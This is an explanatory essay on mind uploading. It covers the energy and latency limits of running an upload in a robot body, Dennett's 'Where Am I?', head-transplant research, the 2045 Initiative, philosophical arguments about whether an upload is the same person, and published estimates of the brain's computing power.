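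Fast uploads would have the opposite problem. To a mind running a thousand times faster than normal, a robot arm that takes half a second to reach for a cup would seem to take more than eight minutes. A simulated body could speed up with the mind, but the speed of light would limit how far apart the computers running the simulation could be. The fastest nerve signals cross a human brain in about one millisecond, and light travels 300 kilometres in that time. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore conclude that computers sharing a real-time brain model should be no more than 300 kilometres apart. At a thousand times normal speed, the limit would be 300 metres.

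### Powering a mind inside a robot

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a spiking brain model would take 10^18 FLOP/s, and they note that a computer this fast would have needed tens of megawatts with 2008 technology. The first machines to reach that speed, in the 2020s, drew about 20 megawatts or more, a million times as much as a brain.

Suppose a humanoid robot carries a battery of 2 kilowatt-hours, roughly what some of the larger current models have. If the battery powered only the mind and left nothing for the motors, it would last

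2,000 Wh ÷ 20 W = 100 hours

for a computer as efficient as the brain, but

2,000 Wh ÷ 20,000,000 W = 0.0001 hours, or 0.36 seconds,

for a 20-megawatt supercomputer. To think for eight hours, the robot would need 160 megawatt-hours. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, the battery would weigh 800 tonnes. The robot would also have to get rid of as much heat as ten thousand kettles produce.

These figures depend on how detailed the brain model has to be. If a model needing only 10^15 FLOP/s were enough, the same technology would use 20 kilowatts and the battery would last six minutes. Running the more demanding model for eight hours on the 2-kilowatt-hour battery would require computers about 80,000 times more efficient. Until then, the robot's mind would have to run on a stationary computer with external power.

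### Steering a body from a distance

In his 1978 story *Where Am I?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined such an arrangement. The narrator, also called Dennett, agrees to recover a nuclear warhead from deep under Tulsa, Oklahoma. The warhead's radiation damages brains but no other tissue, so surgeons remove his brain and keep it alive in a vat in Houston. They fit a tiny radio to each severed nerve ending in his skull and a matching one to the brain. One surgeon describes the operation as merely stretching the nerves.

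When Dennett wakes up, he goes to look at his brain. He believes that all his thoughts happen in the vat, but however hard he tries, he feels that he is standing outside it, looking in. He considers the idea that a person is wherever the body is, but rejects it because two people who swapped brains would also swap bodies. He also doubts that a person is wherever the brain is. If his body robbed a bank in California, he wonders whether locking up the brain in Texas would punish anyone. He then suggests that a person's location may depend on their point of view. He compares his situation to that of workers who handle dangerous materials with mechanical arms, and who feel as if they were inside the sealed chamber although they know they are not.

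Then, underground, the radio links fail one after another. Dennett loses his hearing, his voice, the use of his right hand and his sight. When the last link breaks, he no longer seems to be trapped under Tulsa. He is in Houston without a body. He panics without a pounding heart or a rush of adrenaline, though he still feels a sinking in his bowels, which he no longer has. Later, the surgeons connect his brain to a new body, and he soon gets used to it.

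In the story, keeping the mind at a distance lets Dennett survive the loss of his body, which would have destroyed an on-board brain too. But distance also causes delay. Dennett says he can hardly follow a moving object with his eyes when his brain and body are more than a few miles apart. That is far too pessimistic if the speed of light is the only limit, because a radio signal takes about 0.05 milliseconds to travel five miles and back, and about 5 milliseconds to go from Houston to Tulsa and back.

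A radio signal takes 3.3 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres, or 6.7 milliseconds for the round trip. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, so the round trip by cable would take about 10 milliseconds. A fast nerve carries signals at about 100 metres per second, so the cable adds as much delay as an extra half metre of nerve in each direction. Most people would probably adapt to that. In real networks, routing data and compressing video add further delays, which can be longer than the signal's travel time.

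If an upload running on Earth controlled a robot on the Moon, about 384,000 kilometres away, signals would take 1.3 seconds each way, or 2.6 seconds for the round trip. If the robot dropped a cup from one metre, the cup would land after 1.1 seconds, before the upload had seen it slip. The robot would therefore have to control its own grip and balance, much as the human spinal cord handles some reflexes without waiting for the brain. The upload could tell it where to go and what to pick up, which would feel more like supervising a worker than having a body.

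Near the end of the story, Dennett learns that the technicians have built a computer duplicate of his brain, which receives the same signals and produces the same outputs. He can switch control of his body between the two and notice no difference, until the duplicate and the brain diverge slightly. Whichever is not in control still sees and feels everything the body does but can't move it. When Dennett next flips the switch, the one that had no control takes over and says that the past two weeks were like "being carried around in a cage". A real remote link could fail in the same way if the command channel broke while the sensory channel kept working.

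### Biological bodies

Surgeons have tried moving a living head to another body, but only in animals. According to *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind*, the neurosurgeon Robert White transplanted the head of one rhesus monkey onto the body of another in 1970. The animal lived for several hours. White repeated the surgery several times. The heads could move their eyes and mouths but never gained control of their new bodies, because White had cut the spinal cords.

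The Italian surgeon Sergio Canavero is the main advocate of attempting head transplants in people. A computer programmer with a degenerative muscle disease volunteered to receive the body of a brain-dead donor, but later withdrew. Canavero cites a 2026 study he wrote with surgeons in Moscow as evidence that a severed spinal cord can be reconnected. The team cut through the spinal cords of three pigs halfway along the back and treated the cuts with a surgical sealant. All three stood again and walked unsteadily. Grégoire Courtine, a specialist in spinal rehabilitation in Lausanne, thinks people should ignore Canavero's claims and that no existing technology could make a head transplant work.

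Even if the pig result holds up, it falls far short of showing that a head transplant would work. Each pig kept its own spinal cord, so the two cut ends had been joined before the operation. A transplant would join cords from two different people, and the cut would be in the neck, above the nerves that control the arms and breathing. Walking is also an ambiguous test, because circuits in the spinal cord can produce stepping movements with little help from the brain.

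Like a brain transplant, a head transplant would not be uploading. To put an upload into a biological body, engineers would need to connect a brain model to the body's nerves. Each optic nerve alone has about a million fibres, around a thousand times the number of electrodes in Neuralink's implant. A computer inside the skull would also have to run on about 20 watts, as the brain does, or its heat would damage the surrounding tissue. A radio link to a computer outside the body would avoid that problem but bring back the delay. It is also unclear where the body would come from, since a healthy adult body normally already belongs to someone.

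### Would any body do?

An uploaded brain might be a poor fit for its new body. Standing and walking depend on constant feedback between muscles, joints and nerves, and the brain has adjusted over a lifetime to one set of limbs. Sandberg and Bostrom point to evidence that neurons in the spinal cord also learn, so an upload made from the brain alone would lose some of its control over movement. They suggest that a standard spinal cord model might adapt to the new brain, but that this could take months, as rehabilitation does after an injury. The upload would be more or less paralysed in the meantime.

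Scanning the spinal cord along with the brain would add little work, because the cord weighs only about 2.5 percent as much as the brain and has some 13.5 million neurons, roughly one for every 6,000 in the brain. But scanning the cord would help most if the new body were built like the old one. An upload in a robot with longer arms and no toes would have to relearn much of its movement anyway.

The chemistry of the body may be harder to do without. Blood carries hormones, nutrients, dissolved gases and perhaps immune signals to the brain, and some of these affect mood as well as hunger and thirst. In Dennett's story, the narrator can drink as much as he likes without getting drunk, because the alcohol never reaches his brain in the vat. A robot has no bloodstream, so its upload would still need a simulated one. Sandberg and Bostrom expect this to be fairly simple, because the human body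 contains only about 2,000 to 2,500 small molecules involved in metabolism, and their levels mostly change over seconds or longer, which is slow compared with nerve signals. A model that also had to track protein interactions would be much more complicated, since there are perhaps 650,000 different ones. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether a faithful emulation would have to include hormones, or even the whole body.

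Even if a brain model were connected to a living body, the body's hormones would affect the model only if sensors measured their levels in the blood and sent the readings to the computer. The brain also controls the release of many hormones, so the computer would need a way to send chemical signals back to the body.

A great deal of medical experience, however, suggests that the body matters much less than the brain to being a particular person. People who lose limbs, sight or hearing remain recognisably themselves, as do people who receive someone else's heart or kidney. Sandberg and Bostrom note that people with spinal injuries don't lose their personal identity, and take this as a reason to think that a paralysed upload wouldn't either.

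But these patients have lost only part of what the body contributes. Someone paralysed from the neck down can still see, hear and speak, and their blood still carries the usual hormones to the brain. Their experience is good evidence that a person can survive a great loss of movement and sensation, but it doesn't show that a person could do without body chemistry. Hormone disorders suggest otherwise. An underactive thyroid gland, for example, can make people depressed and slow their thinking. The treatment is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use a standard body, though, because doctors give every patient the same hormone and adjust the dose.

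An upload might therefore manage with a generic body, as long as the body had reasonably human chemistry and the upload had time to learn to use it. The upload might remain the same person in such a body but still be uncomfortable.

### The 2045 Initiative

The best-known plan for moving people into artificial bodies came from the Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov, who founded the 2045 Initiative in 2011. The Moscow Times (2013) reported the timetable he presented at a conference in New York. By 2020, people would control robots remotely with their brains. By 2025, surgeons would be able to transplant a living brain into a life-support system, which could be a robot body. By 2035, people would be able to move a mind into a computer, so robots would no longer have to carry living brains. By 2045, artificial brains would control bodies made of holograms.

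The initiative called these stages Avatar A to D. Avatar A is remote control and Avatar B is a brain transplant, so neither would need a model of the brain. Mind uploading begins only with Avatar C. The order makes some sense, because engineers could develop the robot bodies and their connections to the nerves while neuroscientists worked on the brain. But for Avatar B, surgeons would still have to keep a brain alive outside the body and connect all its nerves to a machine, and doing so would teach them little about how to copy a mind. Avatar D is a hologram, which is only a pattern of light. It couldn't carry a mind or pick anything up, so the upload would still need a computer somewhere else.

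Itskov first hoped to run the project as a non-profit. Fortune's *How would you like to invest in immortality* (2013) reported that he had since decided it needed a business case, and that early investors would get the technology first. The published plan, which Singularity Weblog's *2045* reproduces, predicted that the thought-controlled avatar would become "as popular as a car" between 2015 and 2020. UPI (2013) reported that the initiative considered the first stage already under way, since prototypes of mind-controlled robots existed. A robotic head of Itskov was supposed to be unveiled at the New York conference, but Robohub's *Dreaming of robot avitars*, an attendee's account, says that this never happened.

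The project missed its first two deadlines. In laboratory studies, people with brain implants have moved robotic arms and felt touch through them, but that is far from occupying a whole android. Thought-controlled avatars are also much less common than cars, and nobody has transplanted a human brain into a machine. In *Sociocultural aspects of discussions about a cybernetic substratum* (2017), Itskov defended the project by comparing its aims with ideas from Christianity, Eastern religions and Russian philosophy. He blamed much of the criticism on cultural stereotypes and people's reluctance to change their worldview, and reported no technical results.

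## Would the result be the same person or a copy?

No measurement could show whether an upload is the same person or a copy, because it would remember the original person's life and sincerely claim to be that person either way. Philosophers therefore argue about what makes anyone the same person from one day to the next, and apply their answers to uploading. Most assume for the sake of argument that the technology works perfectly and that the upload is conscious.

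### The trouble with "transfer"

Scan-and-copy produces an upload without moving anything out of the brain. It looks like a move only because slicing the brain for the scan destroys it. A harmless scanner could produce the same upload and leave the person alive.

The word "copy" assumes the opposite, that the upload is somebody new. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2015), who advocate uploading, try to avoid both words and ask whether uploading preserves a person's identity or produces another one.

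"Same" can also mean either exactly alike or one and the same thing. Two copies of a newspaper are exactly alike, but they are still two objects. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. Killing Chalmers would end his life even if the twin survived. An upload could likewise share all of a person's memories and habits without being that person.

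### The duplication argument

Engineers who can run a brain model once can run it twice. The philosopher Eric Olson uses this fact against uploading. The argument in Olson's *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose an upload is the original person whenever it is psychologically continuous with that person, meaning that its memories, beliefs and character come from the person's own in the right way.
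2. Engineers load one scan into two computers, producing uploads A and B.
3. A and B are continuous with the original in exactly the same way, so by step 1 each of them is the original.
4. If A and B are each identical to one person, they are identical to each other.
5. But A and B are two people. A could be in pain while B was asleep, and an operator could delete one and leave the other running.
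6. Step 1 is therefore false, and psychological continuity alone does not make an upload the original person.

The same logic applies to living things. Oxford's Uehiro blog compares uploading with the splitting of an early embryo into identical twins, which happens to about one in 200. Neither twin can be the same individual as the original embryo, because the twins are not the same individual as each other.

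The usual fix is to add to step 1 the condition that the upload is the original only if nobody else is continuous with the original at the same time. A single upload would then be the original person, but two uploads would be two new people with false memories. Olson objects that the second computer has no effect on the first, so it is hard to see how switching it on could change who the first upload is. The condition would also make a harmless scan fatal, because the person in the chair and the upload would both be continuous with the person who sat down, so neither would be that person.

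Closest-continuer theories avoid this result by counting only the best candidate as the original person. The biological brain takes priority if it survives, and otherwise the upload is the person. But this makes an upload's identity depend on events elsewhere. An upload in the next room would be the original person if a technician destroyed the scanned brain, but someone else if the technician forgot.

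Olson also imagines two societies that own the same scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants a replica to question about philosophy, because interrogating the real Wittgenstein would be cruel. The Austrian society wants the real one, to attract foreign visitors. Olson points out that both would have to do the same thing. A supporter of uploading could reply that a perfect psychological replica is Wittgenstein, but if both societies succeeded, there would be two of him.

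### What makes someone the same person?

On the psychological view, which goes back to John Locke, a person continues to exist as long as their mental life continues. Thomas Reid pointed out in 1785 that memory alone can't provide this continuity. An old general might remember being a young officer, and the officer might have remembered a childhood flogging that the general has forgotten. If identity depended on memory alone, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, but the general would not be the boy. Modern versions of the view require only a chain of overlapping memories, intentions and traits, in which each stage causes the next.

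Supporters of the psychological view disagree about what must cause a person's psychology to continue. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber describes a wide version of the view that accepts any cause, including a scan. The narrow version, which Weber considers standard, requires the same brain or other "mental hardware" to continue throughout. Scan-and-copy seems to count as survival only under the wide version.

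Olson favours the view that people are living organisms. Every human organism was once an embryo, so a computer can't be one. Whether or not a scan harms the organism, it doesn't turn it into information and send it anywhere, and Olson makes the same point about brains. A material thing can exchange all its matter over time, as a human body largely does, but not all at once. The biological view has its own difficulty, because it implies that a person would cease to exist if surgeons kept the brain working but destroyed the rest of the body, as in Dennett's story. This is hard to believe, since the person's thoughts would go on.

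In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit questioned whether identity is what people should care about. Suppose surgeons put each half of someone's brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with the original's memories and character. As Chalmers explains, Parfit held that neither patient is the same person as the original, but that both have what matters in survival, which he called "relation R" and which is roughly psychological continuity with the original. On this view, the duplication argument may be sound, but it gives people much less reason to fear being uploaded. Chalmers notes that practical questions would remain, such as which patient had a right to the original's possessions.

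Michael Cerullo goes further and holds that the original person continues in both uploads. Wiley and Koene recommend this theory, called branching identity, in which a mind can split into several descendants with equal claims to its past. Carboncopies, the organisation Koene founded, later published a defence of it. The theory fits how both uploads would feel, but it conflicts with step 4 of the duplication argument unless "same person" is used in a looser sense, which makes the theory hard to distinguish from Parfit's position.

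Some supporters of uploading say that a person is a pattern of information, which can exist in many places at once, just as every copy of *Moby-Dick* is the same novel. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract in this way, and that the leading theories of personal identity deny that they are. Olson thinks people can't be patterns, because patterns don't change and people do, for example when they fall asleep. According to Conscious Entities' *Downloading Hauskeller*, Michael Hauskeller grants that *Ulysses* is the same novel in any medium, but he thinks people are more like its readers. Two readers could have exactly the same thoughts at the same moment and still be two people.

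Susan Schneider and Joseph Corabi doubt that a person could move from a brain to a computer. In a passage that Wiley and Koene quote, they say the person would have to jump there without passing through the space between. Wiley and Koene reply that minds have no location, so nothing has to jump. Their reply won't persuade anyone who thinks, as Olson does, that people are material things.

### Chalmers's two arguments

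Chalmers offers one argument that a person would not survive destructive uploading and one that they would. In the first, pessimistic argument, engineers upload a man called Dave without harming him. The living man is BioDave and the upload is DigiDave.

1. When the brain survives, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the brain survives, DigiDave is not Dave when the procedure destroys the brain.
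3. Therefore, in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

Most people would accept the first premise, since BioDave would presumably keep Dave's house and friends. The second is plausible because the computer does the same thing in both cases, but closest-continuer theorists reject it. Chalmers thinks optimists do better to treat the first case as a split, in which Dave survives as both BioDave and the upload.

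In the optimistic argument, surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain every month with circuits that work in the same way.

1. The person after each month's operation is the same as the person before it.
2. If that is true of every operation, the person after 100 months is Dave.
3. Therefore the person with the fully artificial brain is Dave.

Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say that one of the operations kills Dave. But the surgeons could replace as little as one neuron at a time, and it is hard to believe that replacing one neuron could kill anybody. Chalmers adds that Dave could have a single unbroken stream of consciousness throughout. The surgeons could then do the whole replacement in hours, minutes or seconds. If Dave survives at each of these speeds, perhaps he would also survive if they replaced everything at once, which would make sudden destructive uploading a form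 of survival too.

The two arguments reach opposite conclusions about sudden uploading, so at least one has a false premise. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that survival depends on the intermediate stages of gradual uploading. A ship can keep its identity while its owners replace the planks one by one, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading. He is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, and he calls it the safest method.

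Chalmers also predicts that gradual uploading would convince most people, because their uploaded friends would behave as usual and say that nothing had changed. But suddenly uploaded friends would behave the same way, so their behavior can't show that gradual uploading is better. If Bamford and Danaher (2017) are right in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human* that identity is partly a social construction, other people's acceptance would help to make the upload the same person.

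### Is slow replacement any safer?

Wiley and Koene think it is inconsistent to believe that a person would survive slow replacement but not scan-and-copy. They compare three procedures that produce atom-for-atom identical artificial brains. In slow replacement, tiny devices take over from the neurons a few at a time. In instant replacement, the devices all take over at once. In scan-and-copy, engineers build the artificial brain somewhere else. Instant replacement differs from scan-and-copy mainly in distance, and from slow replacement in speed. If neither difference matters, a person survives either all three procedures or none of them.

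Even slow replacement moves each neuron's work a short distance, because the device can't occupy the same space as the cell. Wiley and Koene put this distance at 10 to 100 micrometres, and note that it adds up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres over a whole brain (860 to 8,600 kilometres for 86 billion neurons). The total proves little, because no single neuron's work moves anywhere near that far. Wiley and Koene make a better argument that any limit on distance would be arbitrary, since it would be strange if the same artificial brain were the original person in the operating theatre but someone else down the corridor.

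Wiley and Koene make a similar argument about speed. Replacing a brain in 100 days means replacing about 10,000 neurons per second, and even Chalmers's schedule of 100 months averages more than 300 per second. They see no reason why survival should turn into death at some particular rate. They find it no more plausible that survival declines gradually as the rate rises, since two identical brains would then contain different amounts of Dave just because one operation took longer.

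Weber accepts that there may be no sharp boundary but thinks speed can still matter. A tree can survive the replacement of its cells over many years, but replacing them all in an instant would produce a new tree. Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, in which a lasting object's earlier states cause its later ones from within. During slow replacement, established parts do most of the causing and each new part has time to become established, whereas after instant replacement new parts do all the causing.

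Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part counts as established after three units of time. If one part is new in each unit, 97 percent of the parts are established at any moment. With five new parts per unit the figure is 85 percent, and with ten it is 70 percent. In general, for steady replacement over a total time T, with a settling time s shorter than T,

share of established parts = 1 − s/T.

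The number of parts cancels out, so the same formula applies to a brain. Weber doesn't say how long an artificial neuron would take to settle in, and the answer makes an enormous difference:

| Time to replace the whole brain | Established share if settling takes 0.1 seconds | Established share if settling takes one day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | Over 99.99999% | 99% |
| One day | Over 99.999% | 0% by the end |
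| One minute | 99.8% | 0% by the end |
| One second | 90% | 0% by the end |

It is also unclear what settling in would involve, since each device does the old neuron's whole job from the start. Weber suggests that a part becomes established by participating in the brain's activity. If a fraction of a second of activity is enough, replacing a brain in one minute would be almost as safe as taking years.

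The size of each step matters too. One of Chalmers's monthly operations replaces about 860 million neurons at once but leaves 99 percent of the brain established. If surgeons instead replaced half the brain, waited a year, and then replaced the other half, the established share would fall to 50 percent twice but never to zero. Half may be enough to preserve the person, since surgeons sometimes remove half of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy, and Wiley and Koene note that doctors and families say the patient survived.

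If a person could survive the two-stage operation but not a single complete replacement, it would be because an established part of the brain was always there to take in the new part. This difference is principled, so Weber has a good answer to the charge of inconsistency. But it matters only if a person needs the same hardware to continue existing, as the narrow psychological view holds. On the wide view, the only reason to prefer slow replacement is the chance to notice mistakes.

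Slow replacement doesn't rule out duplication either. If surgeons kept the removed neurons alive and reassembled them, the original brain might wake up beside the artificial one. Thomas Hobbes described a similar puzzle about a ship whose old planks someone saves and puts back together. Weber's account would favour the artificial brain because it never stopped working, but the reassembled brain would contain all the original cells.

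### What philosophers think

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked academic philosophers about uploading. As PhilPeople's *Survey questions* records, the wording was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report the results. They invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed the survey. About 1,000 gave an opinion on uploading:

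| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or lean towards death | 551 | 54.2% |
| Accept or lean towards survival | 279 | 27.5% |
| Other | 187 | 18.4% |

Only a sixth of participants had to answer this question, and it was optional for the rest. Bourget and Chalmers therefore looked separately at those who had to answer, and adjusted the figures for gender and specialism. Participants still chose "death" about twice as often as "survival".

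Philosophers were more evenly divided about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and rebuilds it from new matter. 40 percent chose death and 35 percent chose survival. Doubts about whether a computer could be conscious may explain part of the difference. The uploading question didn't specify whether the replacement was sudden or gradual, so the result doesn't show how many philosophers share Chalmers's preference for the gradual method.

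### What depends on the answer

The dispute is about whether destructive uploading would extend a person's life or end it and leave a successor. Chalmers notes that the question already matters to people who arrange to have their brains preserved, because they can leave instructions. A pessimist might ask future doctors to revive the original brain and never to make an upload instead, while an optimist could accept whichever became possible first.

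Emulating Dave's brain at a given level of detail takes the same amount of computing whether the result is Dave or someone new with his memories.

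## How have people estimated the computing power of the human brain?

People have estimated the brain's computing power from the number of signals between neurons, from parts of the brain whose job they understand, from the brain's energy supply, and from the amount of information it moves around. Nobody has measured it, because nobody knows which events in the brain count as computation. Most estimates lie between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, although a few are far higher. Many of the estimates come from people who wanted to know when computers might match human abilities, which is a different problem from emulating a person.

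### Matching a brain and emulating one

A computer matches a brain if it can do every mental task the brain can do, by any method. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives examples of such tasks, including solving a complex software problem within an hour and reviewing a paper for the journal *Nature* within a week. AI systems can now do work of this kind without modelling anyone's brain.

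Mind uploading would instead require an emulation of one particular brain. Carlsmith deliberately leaves this out and considers only a system's inputs and outputs.

A faithful emulation would have all the original brain's abilities, so a computer powerful enough to run one is also powerful enough to match the brain. But matching the brain might take less computing power than emulating it, because there may be a more efficient way to do the same tasks. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge. If an old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough to cross the river, but a better design might need fewer. An exact replica of the old bridge would still need all 100,000.

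In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2005, he separately put the upper limit for simulating a particular personality at 10^19. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for emulation range from 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP/s, depending on how much biological detail the model includes.

### Counting signals

The most common method is to multiply the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron and the number of signals each synapse receives per second. Kurzweil's 1999 calculation was

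10^11 neurons × 10^3 synapses × 200 signals per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

The last factor, 200 signals per second, is probably much too high. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil based it on the five milliseconds that a connection takes to reset, which makes it close to a maximum rate rather than an average. Neurons don't have enough energy to fire that often. Carlsmith cites a 2003 study by Peter Lennie, who calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in every neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. At 13 spikes per second, the brain would need more energy than the whole body normally uses. Lennie's own estimate for the cortex was 0.16 spikes per second. With one signal per second instead of 200, Kurzweil's formula gives 10^14.

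The formula also assumes that each signal requires one calculation. This is reasonable if the receiving neuron only adds the signal's strength to a running total. If the exact timing matters, or if a neuron's branches process signals before they reach the cell body, each signal might need a hundred calculations or more. Kurzweil allows a thousand in his higher figure for simulating a personality.

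Others have used the same method with different numbers. Freitas (1996) assumed ten signals per second, and Dix (2005) assumed 100. Bostrom (1998) counted each signal as five bits. Malickas (1996) used such wide ranges for synapses and firing rates that the highest result is a thousand times the lowest. Seitz's figure of 2 × 10^12 appears to be mistaken. Seitz assumed at least 50 billion neurons, each with 20,000 synapses and firing 40 times per second. But 50 billion × 40 is already 2 × 10^12, so the calculation seems to omit the synapses. Including them would raise the result at least ten-thousandfold.

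Several of these estimates agree fairly well, but they don't confirm each other because, as Carlsmith points out, they all rest on the same approach. If that approach is wrong, none of them is reliable.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec started with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It sends signals to the brain through about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Moravec assumed that each ganglion cell reports edges and movement in one small patch of the scene. In his experience with robot vision, a computer needed about 100 calculations to detect an edge or a movement. He allowed ten detections per second, because people can't tell individual images apart when they arrive faster than that. The whole retina would then need

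10^6 cells × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second.

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as his figure for the retina's weight. He rounded this to 100,000 and multiplied it by his estimate of 10^9 calculations per second for the retina, which gave about 10^14 for the whole brain. Merkle made a similar estimate and got 10^12 to 10^14.

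This method has the advantage of not depending on how neurons work internally, but the retina does more than Moravec assumed. It also anticipates the path of moving objects, adapts to changes in brightness, and signals when something expected fails to appear. Researchers have since trained artificial neural networks to predict how ganglion cells respond to natural images. According to Carlsmith, networks of this kind would need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s to cover the whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. They may use more computation than necessary because they are trained to predict the cells' firing rather than just do the retina's job. The experiments also covered only a small number of cells, so the figure for a million ganglion cells is very uncertain.

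Scaling from the retina to the brain is also uncertain. Moravec took the retina to weigh 0.02 grams, but another estimate is 0.4 grams, which would make the brain only about 4,000 times heavier. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Moravec preferred to scale by size because neurons in the retina are unusually small and tightly packed, while Anders Sandberg preferred to count neurons. Depending on the scaling factor, Moravec's retina estimate implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain, and the neural network estimates imply 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Neither range accounts for the possibility that the rest of the brain works differently from the retina. The retina probably learns less than most of the brain, and its signals flow mainly in one direction.

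### Energy limits

Merkle also estimated the brain's computing power from its energy supply. Many long axons have an insulating coat with gaps called nodes of Ranvier, and a spike jumps from one gap to the next. If 10 of the brain's 20 watts power these jumps, and each jump costs about 5 × 10^−15 joules, the brain can afford

10 W ÷ (5 × 10^−15 J) = 2 × 10^15 jumps per second.

Merkle converted jumps into synaptic operations using the number of synapses along a given length of axon, and again arrived at about 2 × 10^15 per second, with a range of 10^13 to 10^16. The result depends heavily on how much of the brain's energy is used to send spikes. One later estimate for grey matter is 17 percent. If that applied to the whole brain, spikes would use 3.4 watts and the calculation would give 7 × 10^14 jumps per second.

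Physics sets a much higher limit. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information always releases at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature (310 K), this comes to about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A brain running on 20 watts could therefore erase at most

20 W ÷ (3 × 10^−21 J) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

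A computer that combines two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit result erases at least 8 bits, unless it keeps one of the inputs. An ideal computer using as much power as the brain could therefore do no more than about 9 × 10^20 such operations per second. Today's most efficient multiplier circuit designs erase about 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the limit to about 10^19 per second.

These would be upper limits on what it takes to match a brain if the brain worked like an ordinary computer. But a computation can in principle erase almost no information, and a process that uses very little of the brain's energy might take many arithmetic steps to imitate. Several experts Carlsmith consulted were still confident that the true requirement is far below the limit. Carlsmith agrees that it is unlikely to exceed the limit but doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

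### Moving information around

The speed at which a brain moves information may be a clue to how much computing it does, because a processor needs data to reach it quickly enough to be useful. The research project AI Impacts measured this speed in traversed edges per second, where an edge is one connection in a network. If every signal through a synapse counts as one traversed edge, the brain's rate is between 2 × 10^13 and 6 × 10^14 per second. AI Impacts also found that eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each traversed edge per second. Applying this ratio to the brain gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, according to *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020), a summary of the longer study.

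The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a much lower figure with a similar argument. He compared the brain with the V100, an Nvidia processor that performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and judged that the brain could move information no better than the chip. The brain's computing power might then be 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The two results differ by a factor of at least 100 because a supercomputer and a single chip have different ratios of computing to communication, and nobody knows the brain's ratio. Carlsmith mentions both estimates but did not check them.

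### What people remember

Thomas Landauer, a psychologist and not the physicist who studied erasure, estimated the brain's memory rather than its speed. In 1986, he used the results of memory experiments to calculate that people retain about two bits for each second they are awake. Over 70 years of 16-hour days, this would come to

2 bits × 57,600 seconds × 365 days × 70 years ≈ 3 × 10^9 bits.

Sandberg and Bostrom give Landauer's own total as 1.5 × 10^9 bits, or 10^9 after allowing for forgetting. The lower figure is about 125 megabytes, less than a typical film download. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses stored one bit, the brain would hold 100,000 times as much.

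The mathematician John von Neumann had made a much higher estimate in 1958 by assuming that the brain records every impulse. With 10^10 nerve cells each receiving 14 bits per second, a lifetime's impulses add up to about 10^20 bits.

Landauer's figure covers what people can show they remember in a test. It leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. The brain may also use far more storage than the information requires, for instance by keeping the same memory in many places. A program that only had to answer questions about someone's past might need only about as much storage as Landauer estimated. An emulation would probably need much more, since nobody knows how to separate a person's memories from the synapses that store them.

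### The estimates side by side

Sandberg and Bostrom collected many of these figures in an appendix to their roadmap. The two highest are based on counts of molecules. The philosopher Paul Thagard suggested in 2002 that every protein molecule in the brain might act as a processor. The physicist Jack Tuszynski (2006) counted the protein units in microtubules, the tiny tubes that help cells keep their shape, and assumed these units switch between states within nanoseconds.

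| Estimate | Assumption that drives it | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | The brain is a scaled-up retina | 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Seitz, undated | At least 50 billion neurons fire 40 times per second | 2 × 10^12 |
| Moravec, 1988 to 1999 | The brain is a scaled-up retina | 10^14 |
| Freitas, 1996 | 10^10 neurons with 10^3 synapses receive 10 signals per second | 10^14 (in bits) |
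| Merkle, 1989 | Energy limits the number of spikes | 2 × 10^15 (10^13 to 10^16) |
| Malickas, 1996 | 10^11 neurons with 10^2 to 10^4 synapses receive 100 to 1,000 signals per second | 10^15 to 10^18 |
| Dix, 2005 | 10^10 neurons with 10^4 synapses receive 100 signals per second | 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^11 neurons with 10^3 synapses receive 200 signals per second | 2 × 10^16 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^11 neurons with 5 × 10^3 synapses receive 100 five-bit signals per second | 10^17 |
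| No author given | Each neuron has 10^4 compartments that need separate calculations | 1.2 × 10^18 |
| Thagard, 2002 | Every protein molecule is a processor | 10^23 |
| Tuszynski, 2006 | Microtubule units switch within nanoseconds | 10^28 |

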